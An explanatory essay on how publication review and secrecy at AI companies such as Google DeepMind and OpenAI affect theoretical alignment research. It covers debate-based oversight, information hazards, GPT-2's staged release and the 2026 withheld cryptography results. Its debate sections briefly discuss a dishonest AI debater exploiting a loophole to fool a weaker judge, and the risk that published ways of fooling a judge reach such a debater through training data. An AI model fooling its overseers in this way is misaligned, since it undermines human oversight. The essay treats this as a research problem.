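# Publication review and secrecy at AI companies and their effect on theoretical alignment research

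## Alignment theory and the route from an idea to publication

AI companies and a small group of non-profits now do much of the research on making AI systems safe, which might once have been done in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces this shift and notes that, as a result, researchers inside a company need their employer's permission to publish. Publication review is a company's internal process for approving, changing, delaying or refusing the release of research. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both have such a process. According to Transformer, both tightened restrictions on what staff could publish or post online from about 2022, as they began to turn research into products.

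Several researchers have since complained in public, and some have left. Few of those who have spoken up are theorists, so it is harder to establish how the rules affected theoretical alignment research.

### What alignment theory is

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a slightly broader definition that also includes avoiding harmful side effects and staying under human oversight. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure its behaviour and adjust the training.

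Alignment theory is the part of alignment research that mainly produces definitions, arguments, proofs or proposed procedures. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announces a new academic journal that will start with this kind of work. Its topics include the theory of agents, formal safety proofs, the learning-theoretic properties of AI models and "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Many other alignment researchers do experimental work. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, estimated that "iterative alignment" (nudging a trained model by optimising its output) has more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense", most of them in company teams.

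One theoretical question is how a weak judge can check the work of a stronger system, such as an AI system's answer to a problem that no human can solve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates the problem of designing a training process that teaches a model to compute something its trainers cannot from the problem of checking afterwards that the trained model really computes it. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems take turns arguing about an answer and a human judge decides from the transcript.

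Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are, has an exact result about an idealised debate. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question (no faster than some fixed power of that length), the judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists expect PSPACE to extend far beyond what the judge could solve alone. The first paper on debate, in 2018, was motivated by the idea that a human could therefore supervise a system of that power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* treats this conclusion as too quick and argues that any study of the problem should centre on learning. Eight years after the first paper, theorists still disagree about what the right theorem would be.

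### Why theory leans on open discussion

Experiments can answer part of the question about weak judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate or seeing the answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which is a problem for proposals to replace the human judge with a weaker model. But experimenters can only use the debaters and judges they have. An earlier study, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared oversight methods across four games and found that every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Researchers can still only argue about whether any of these methods would work on a system far stronger than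 today's.

Theorists depend on critics to find gaps in their proofs or show that a definition misses what its author wanted to define. This exchange usually starts well before there is a paper. Ideas circulate as shared documents and forum posts, and some never get any further. Arb Research excludes from its review what it calls "gdoc samizdat", the unpublished Google documents that pass between researchers, and admits that the review mostly captures work of the kind "you can write a paper on already". Any count of published papers also omits this unpublished work.

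The main public venue is the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of the community discussion site LessWrong. It opened in 2018 as the successor to the smaller Agent Foundations Forum, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Transformer explains that authors become members by winning the trust of existing members, usually through good posts on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment is not enough. Their posts then get detailed discussion quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected other reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave for avoiding the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did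 not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy.

Transformer's main criticism of this arrangement is that a small circle of people who share funders, offices and friends ends up judging its own ideas. The founders of the Alignment journal complain that feedback on forums is "extremely uneven and illegible", and that only the most popular work gets deep expert review. MacKinlay and Riedel point out that careful foundational work is often unsuited to machine-learning conferences too, for instance because it improves no benchmark score. A theorist at a company who cannot post to a forum may therefore have no good second outlet, whereas an experimentalist can wait for the next conference deadline.

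AI tools may reduce the need for outsiders to catch errors in proofs, since a company could run them in-house. The Alignment journal plans to use such tools to flag checkable errors, and its founders mention a commercial service that reviews a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50. The tools are less helpful for deciding whether a theorem addresses the right problem, and outsiders still cannot build on ideas they have not seen.

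### How a company clears a paper

Procedures differ between companies and change over time, but accounts from Google and OpenAI fit a common sequence. Suppose a theorist suspects that a proposed debate procedure has a loophole that lets a dishonest debater win.

Review can start before a theorist has written anything. In 2020 Google told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics, including face analysis and the categorisation of people by race or political affiliation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Alignment was not among the examples. Researchers can also avoid a project because they expect it to be refused. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the prospect of refusal "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on".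 Transformer does not give this person's field, so the remark may not cover theory.

Researchers next write up the idea in an internal document. Colleagues can read and correct it, and it can stay internal indefinitely without anyone formally refusing to publish it. Stopping at this stage is a serious loss for theory, because outside critics would normally look for flaws in the rough version.

The theorist then needs a manager's backing, which may not be enough. In *Career Update*, an account of leaving Google DeepMind after seven years, Carlini (2025) praises the managers there and blames the leadership. Approval had become considerably harder to get over several years, and Carlini got papers out only by being willing to "force my way through", which a junior researcher would presumably find harder. However, Carlini works on the security of machine learning, where a paper may describe a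 working attack on a real product, a risk that a paper about an idealised judge doesn't carry.

Once a manager supports the paper, it goes to reviewers outside the research team. Legal staff look for trade secrets and liability, and communications staff look for anything that might embarrass the company. Security staff consider whether the result would help an attacker, and someone has to judge whether it would benefit a competitor. The wording changes at this stage. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that a senior manager at Google told researchers, shortly before they published a study on content recommendation, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff whose comments were mostly about appearances and seldom about rigour.

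A company can also delay a paper at this stage, for example through an embargo, a fixed period during which authors must hold back finished work. The Financial Times, in a report excerpted on Slashdot, described a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers at Google DeepMind. The theorist's paper about a loophole might pass quickly, because it contains no trade secret and would give a competitor little. But if the company relies on the debate procedure in its own safety plans, the communications staff might be slower to approve the paper.

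The company may then approve the paper, send it back for cuts or refuse it. *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers* describes such a final say, including the right to stop a paper, as the de facto policy at many companies. After approval, the author posts to a forum or uploads a preprint, which is a public version that has not yet gone through a journal or conference. The former employee said that the same reviewers checked blog posts and papers at OpenAI. A two-week check hardly matters for a paper that took a year to write, but it can delay a forum reply until the discussion is over.

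Conversation with outsiders may need clearance too. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had violated policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI itself had brought in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both his account and the company's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". His contact with METR concerned a security incident, not theory, but a theorist at the company would have reason to hesitate before sending a draft to a friend. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind have objected to non-disparagement clauses in their contracts.

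Company control can extend to what outsiders write. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by evaluation firms it has not worked with before.

Some informal discussion stays open. In January 2026 a member of OpenAI's alignment team posted *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* on Windows on Theory and cross-posted it to LessWrong. The post is a personal commentary on the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it opens with a note that the views are not OpenAI's. Because it discusses a competitor's public document, it is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats its own unfinished work.

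### Slowed, reshaped or driven out

Publication review could affect alignment theory in three ways, and each would leave different traces.

Publication review could delay results. Evidence of this would be dates showing a gap between a finished draft and its release, along with some sign that the researchers spent that time waiting rather than revising. A long gap alone is weak evidence because theorists revise a great deal.

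Publication review could lead researchers to choose other topics or other wording. Comparing an internal draft with the published version would show whether the wording had changed, but outsiders rarely see the drafts. For topics, the best evidence would be a researcher's own account of abandoning a project because they expected the company to refuse publication. A change in subject matter at the companies would also be evidence, provided that theorists at universities and non-profits did not make the same change in the same years.

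Restrictions on publishing could also drive people or projects out of the company. The evidence for this is the reason people give for leaving, preferably at the time, and it is stronger if the same project resumes elsewhere. Carlini's letter provides such evidence for security research. An account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is closer to alignment. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what was fit to publish. However, he was explaining why he suspected other people had left, so his account is second-hand evidence of their motives.

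A count of departures alone would mislead, because some researchers leave for reasons other than publication review. The alignment researcher who writes as turntrout says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the reason for resigning was the company's military contracts.

### Rival explanations

Commercial priorities could produce much the same pattern without publication review. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web counts two more safety teams that the company closed by February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a flagship model at Google DeepMind had missed three release deadlines and that a reorganisation had drawn the laboratory closer to its parent company. Managers under such pressure have little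 reason to fund theoretical research. This explanation is the hardest to separate from publication review, because a company that fears its competitors may both shrink its theory group and tighten its publication rules.

Researchers may have turned to experiments because they now had large models to experiment on. Krueger told Transformer that many feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. People who join a company for access to its models are unlikely to spend their time there on theorems. If the availability of large models is the main reason for the shift, theory should also have become a smaller share of research outside the companies.

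Shorter timelines (earlier expected dates for human-level AI) also discourage theoretical research. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described to Transformer how someone who expects AGI within two years might reason: "We can't be standing around writing." That person has reason to drop a slow theoretical programme and to write up less of whatever work replaces it.

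Finally, researchers sometimes drop an approach because they change their minds. Outsiders know that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a neural network) only because the company announced it. When a theorist quietly gives up on an approach, the publication list looks the same as if a reviewer had blocked the paper. Outsiders can sometimes tell the two apart from researchers' testimony, but people who resign in protest are more likely to write about it than people who lost interest in a proof.

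## The case for withholding research, and staged release

A reviewer who blocks a paper may be right to do so. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, but academics and non-profit researchers have also argued for keeping some AI research private. They worry about information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information becomes known. Publication could help people who intend harm, or developers who are less careful than the author. Those developers could also use a safety result to build more powerful systems. These arguments hold only under particular conditions, and alignment theory meets fewer of them than most AI research does.

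### Publication that helps attackers

A paper can help some readers misuse a technology and others guard against misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework for judging which effect is larger.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A state laboratory might make the discovery itself, and an amateur might not understand the paper. Publication makes the most difference to people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had narrowly missed it, while code helps less skilled ones. Trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, help people who cannot afford to train their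 own.

Publishing a paper helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a good defence exists and they can spread that defence easily. Software bugs usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

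Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that AI misuse often resembles the lock case because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. People identify each other by voice, and no patch can change that habit. Detectors may not help much, because attackers can train against them and screening every call would amount to surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and said that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their framework considers only the security benefits of publication, so it cannot settle by itself whether to publish a paper.

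Little alignment theory is useful to such attackers. An appendix to the same paper covers developers who use a technology negligently, which is closer to the theorist's situation. The main remedy in that case is to fix the technology, which other researchers can do after publication. For example, publishing a loophole in a debate procedure would warn every developer who planned to rely on the procedure, including the careless ones.

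The attacker could also be an AI system. Developers train models on public text, so a detailed account of how to fool a judge might reach the AI debater that the judge is supposed to check. This is a stronger reason to keep the working details of an oversight procedure out of training data than to keep them from other researchers.

### Help to less careful rivals

The best-known argument for secrecy between developers comes from the philosopher Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If all developers share their algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the front. A leader with close rivals cannot easily pause. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months after everything else works. A leader whose advantage is shorter than six months must either skip that work or fall behind a team that skips it.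 The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Secrecy could preserve a lead long enough for the leader to use some of it for safety work.

The argument therefore requires that rivals need the secret to catch up, that the resulting lead is longer than the delay needed for safety, and that the leader uses the time for safety. The leader must also be more careful than its rivals, which any company can easily believe about itself. It is doubtful that the lead is currently long enough. One anonymous source in a December 2026 Reuters report, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, which is half the delay in Bostrom's illustration.

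Bostrom did not extend the argument to safety research. He called openness about safety measures plausibly positive, and favoured enough openness for outsiders to contribute to a project's safety work. He also saw a political drawback to secrecy, because it makes a small group more likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

Part of Bostrom's analysis counts against withholding safety papers. He feared that more openness across AI as a whole would leave less time to solve the control problem, his name for alignment. He reasoned that safety work would be fairly open anyway, so extra openness would help capabilities research more. A company that puts its alignment papers through the same restrictive review as its capabilities papers removes the openness he assumed.

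### Safety results that speed up capabilities

A published safety result might help a rival company improve its models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast therefore has reason to hesitate before publishing similar methods.

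Alignment researchers have argued on their forums about withholding research, mostly over interpretability. In one exchange, a participant who favoured caution pointed out that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability work, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. The same participant thought that anyone racing to build AGI would want to hire the leading interpretability researchers, and that publication norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. A sceptic replied that many people already struggle to improve the performance of neural networks, so research with another aim is unlikely to improve it by accident. The sceptic argued that researchers should withhold work only when they have a specific suspicion of harm, as physicists did with measurements on graphite for nuclear reactors, and that the harm to interpretability from a general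 norm of caution would outweigh the benefits. The advocate of caution answered that the physicists who discovered fission had not been working on weapons either.

Neither side had much evidence. They discussed a bet on whether machine-learning engineers would rank interpretability papers among the most useful things to read, but cited no survey of engineers. The sceptic extended the argument to theory, and thought that proving facts about machine learning was just as unlikely to improve performance.

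That seems right for most alignment theory. A proof that a certain oversight scheme fails, for example, gives engineers nothing to build. The exception is theory that describes a training process. If theorists found a form of debate that reliably taught a model to compute what its trainers could not, the finding would advance capabilities as well as safety, and no reviewer could separate the two.

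### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with believable paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, so it published a paper and the smallest of four versions but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the full dataset. This began a staged release, a compromise between publishing and withholding in which a developer releases a model or result in steps, with time between them to look for harm.

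| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI offered the two larger versions to selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI published a six-month report and named four partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released the full model and its final findings |

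The partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They studied how convincing people found the model's text, whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda, what biases it had, and how easily software could detect its output. In Cornell's study, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Its own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

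The absence of misuse does not show that the delay worked, since few people may have wanted to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI also did not fully control the timing. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one in full, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

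OpenAI had called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Within weeks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the comparison was wrong. A security researcher who finds a bug tells the software's maker, waits for a patch and then publishes. The weakness in this case was the public's willingness to believe what it reads, which nobody makes or maintains, so OpenAI had no one to notify and no patch to wait for. OpenAI had also given no date for a full release. EFF thought that waiting would increase the danger, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while everyone else remained ignorant of it. It also complained that journalists had received access before independent researchers, and that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment to support it.

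OpenAI later addressed some of this by giving outside researchers access and releasing the full model after nine months. But nobody had patched anything by then, and the best available detector was one its makers would not rely on alone.

Shevlane and Dafoe also thought the comparison was poor, but they drew nearly the opposite lesson. In their view, advocates of openness had borrowed the most from computer security, including the assumption that knowing about an attack leads to a defence. If no defence is available, publication may only add attackers. EFF expected capable attackers to get the technology regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe responded to this kind of argument that many would-be attackers are much less capable than a state, and that delay can still hinder them.

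In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried to draw general guidance from such disputes, issuing six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to work out and report the likely consequences of their work, leaders to review those consequences early and credit staff who identify harms, and conferences to consider those consequences in peer review. Its background material also describes ways to release risky work. Researchers can wait until a safeguard is ready, announce a publication date in advance, hold the work until a rival is about to publish, or share it first with trusted experts.

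The same material warns that reviewers may be tempted to hold back safe and useful research out of caution, and that a company may present protecting its intellectual property as responsible publication. The Partnership on AI suggests identifying low-risk work quickly so that it can go ahead. Most alignment theory would qualify as low-risk.

### Releasing an argument in stages

OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages because the model had four versions of different strengths. A developer can also let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights, and can later withdraw their access. An argument has no weaker version to release first, and nobody can withdraw it from a person who has understood it. A theorist who wants to release an argument cautiously can only delay it, show it to a few people or publish part of it.

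A delay is worthwhile if somebody uses the time, as OpenAI's partners did by testing the model. Withholding a new argument from its critics wastes the time, because they can't examine it.

Researchers who withhold a paper can still get some criticism by showing it to a few trusted people. The Partnership on AI proposes a pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, who could advise on difficult publication decisions. A similar pool could find errors in proofs. But the right experts would have to be chosen in advance, and the person who would see the flaw in a definition may be someone the author has never heard of. The agreements would also prevent the experts from building on the idea in public.

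Partial publication has different problems. An author might state a theorem and withhold the proof, or announce that an oversight scheme has a flaw without describing it. Developers would then know not to rely on the scheme, but they could not repair it or check the claim. Skilled readers might also reconstruct the missing part, since knowing that a proof exists makes it considerably easier to find.

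Research results are easier to check in some fields than in others. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can verify a complete attack on an encryption scheme by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results need a formal proof that a computer can check, and human experts must often still decide whether the theorem is the intended one. Results in alignment theory are nearly always this hard to check, so critics need to see the whole argument.

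### Secrecy by choice at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Some theorists have chosen secrecy without a company requiring it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment theory. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

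Soares gave three reasons for withholding MIRI's research. MIRI was trying to understand the foundations of intelligent behaviour, and a real advance there might help people build more powerful systems. He also wanted researchers to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share. Finally, explaining unfinished work to outsiders took time away from research. The last two reasons don't depend on how dangerous a particular result is, and a company theorist might find them just as persuasive.

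MIRI still published some research. In the same season as the nondisclosure policy, its researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, a long account of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Garrabrant released further mathematical work in 2020 and 2021. In December 2020 MIRI said that its private research had made too little progress and that it was moving away from that programme. By January 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

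Outsiders saw too little of the private programme to tell whether criticism would have saved it, so its failure is poor evidence that secrecy harms theory. MIRI's decision to withhold theoretical work is more useful as a comparison with companies, because MIRI had no product to protect and no communications department to satisfy. Company theorists who publish little may also do so partly because they prefer to.

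### The cryptography results of 2026

In late 2026, AI companies withheld theoretical results that they considered hazardous. The results were in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret. The companies had been more open that summer. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

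The later results concerned cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

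The government's role went beyond disclosure. According to Reuters sources quoted by Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported the same request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings. Geo News notes that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and one source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

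A day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, set out her position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when defenders need time, but she objected to slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attack and peer review, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's health. The joint statement cites her in support. Its restrictions on methods fit her view of disclosure, but the reported pause is the kind of slowdown she objected to.

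The case for temporarily withholding the methods is good by Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. An attacker could use the methods against real systems. A defence already exists, but defenders need time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. The main weakness of the case is that two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others can too. The companies also gave no date for publishing their methods, the same kind of omission that EFF criticised in 2019.

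Alignment theory seldom fits this pattern because it rarely concerns a deployed system and has no equivalent of the post-quantum standards. If a theorist shows that a leading oversight proposal fails, developers may have no sound replacement, and the search for one would go faster with more people.

The reasoning does carry over to a theoretical result that reveals a flaw in an oversight method already in use. Responsible disclosure, as practiced in computer security, would suit that case better than it suited GPT-2, because only a few developers run the most capable systems and a theorist could warn them directly. They could then agree on a publication date that gives the developers time to change the method. This would justify an embargo of weeks or months on a small number of papers.

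## Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some finished papers for six months to keep competitors from using Google's research. A careful developer might want to withhold a dangerous result for about as long. The restrictions began in 2020 in Google's research division, part of which later merged with DeepMind. The best documentary evidence is a set of internal webpages from 2020 that Reuters quoted. Public evidence of the later rules comes almost entirely from current and former staff who spoke to journalists anonymously.

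### The 2020 review of "sensitive topics"

Google's standard review already checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, the company added a review of "sensitive topics". Dave and Dastin's Reuters report, reprinted in Insurance Journal, lists some of the dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles, biases in Google's own services, and systems that recommend or personalise web content. According to one internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

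In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. One of the papers, *What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values*, concerned alignment in a broad sense. It discusses the kind of software that YouTube uses to choose what each person sees. A draft mentioned YouTube and warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to strike a positive tone, but added that they need not hide from "the real challenges". The authors then removed every reference to Google products. In the published version, the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". That version also gave no credit to Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

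This is a documented example of company reviewers reshaping alignment work. The reviewers had a particular reason to care, because the draft criticised a technology that Google runs and named the product. They would find much less to object to in a theorem about an imaginary debate.

Review could also take a lot of researchers' time. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about a paper showing that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors cut a discussion of copyright and European privacy law, and Google then published the paper.

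The best-known dispute became public in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left Google after a disagreement about a paper. The paper argued that AI systems that mimic human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish it. Google says it accepted her resignation and made it take effect sooner. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, said the paper focused on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so the dispute is poor evidence about how that review worked.

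Mitchell and three other staff researchers told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, but conceded that too many checks could become "cumbersome". In February 2021, executives at Google Research promised to make the approval process smoother and more consistent by the end of June, and to deal better with research critical of Google's business, according to a recording obtained by Reuters and summarised in botgadget's *Google reportedly promises change to research team after high-profile firings* (2021).

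DeepMind was still a separate part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at this time, and Reuters did not report whether DeepMind's scientists followed the same procedure. Although the 2020 disputes are part of the merged laboratory's history, they therefore do not show how DeepMind treated its alignment researchers in those years.

### Products before papers

Google became more protective of its AI research after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Early the next year, it told researchers they could publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeats this from a Washington Post report, which relied on sources who knew about the meeting where Google announced the change. Google acted partly because it was concerned that its own papers had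 helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. It also sped up its product launches.

The 2023 rule could have meant that reviewers only checked whether Google wanted to use a finding first, or that every paper had to wait for a product. The second reading would have kept a proof about an idealised judge from ever being published, since it contains nothing to put into a product. The first is much more plausible, because the stated concern was about helping competitors, and under it the proof would pass at once. Even then, a theorist whose work had a practical use would have had to wait for another team to decide what to do with it.

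In April 2023 Google merged its Brain team, then part of Google Research, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became chief executive. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger for Bloomberg as an attempt to keep up in the AI race. Hassabis wrote in the announcement on Google DeepMind's website that the work required "greater speed" and simpler decisions.

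The merger gave one organisation responsibility for both open-ended research and Google's main AI products. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the later publication limits to the merger, and reports that teams working on commercial versions of Google's Gemini models have better access to resources than research teams. A theorist at the merged laboratory might therefore have lost support for a project as well as permission to publish it.

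### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the purpose was to protect the company's lead. Several other outlets summarised the report, but they all relied on the same interviews and so do not independently confirm it.

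The most specific new rule was the embargo, which Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describes as a six-month wait for content on generative AI that the company considers "strategic". ITdaily reports that papers sometimes stayed under embargo for "up to" six months. A theorist planning around a conference would need to know whether the wait is fixed and when it starts, but neither account gives a start date.

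Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which doesn't say how many people had to approve a paper or what positions they held. Three former scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed Gemini was weaker than models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. ITdaily goes further, describing such comparisons and sensitive information about Gemini as unpublishable. Under a ban, outsiders would never see work that a reluctant company might still release after months of argument.

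One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the Transformer paper" for general use today. That 2017 Google paper introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. The rules are meant to prevent cases like this, in which Google published a general method and a competitor used it to build a product that took Google by surprise.

Staff also described two papers that the company had held back. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, one showed Google's own models performing worse than others and the other exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily adds that DeepMind blocked work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid seeming "hostile". None of these outlets gives the papers' titles, authors or dates, so outsiders cannot judge the value of the withheld research.

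The fear of seeming hostile in the second example is a concern about reputation, and in that respect the case resembles the 2020 reviews more than the embargo. Protecting trade secrets does not explain it, because a paper about a flaw in OpenAI's model reveals little about how Google builds Gemini. The case also differs from responsible disclosure, which ends in publication.

DeepMind did not dispute that its policy had changed. It said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In the reply, as Nolan and the other journalists relay it, DeepMind neither confirmed nor denied the embargo. The policy change is therefore well established, but its details rest on anonymous testimony. Carlini's resignation letter from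 the same year supports the staff's general complaint on the record, but not the fixed waiting period.

Some staff said they had left because of the restrictions. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer" for a researcher. The summaries do not give these people's fields, so it is unclear whether any of them were theorists.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under them. She may be reading the rules too broadly, because the reported embargo applied to strategic work on generative AI, and it is not obvious that a protein model would qualify. It is also unclear whether work on alignment theory would.

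### Which theoretical work the rules would catch

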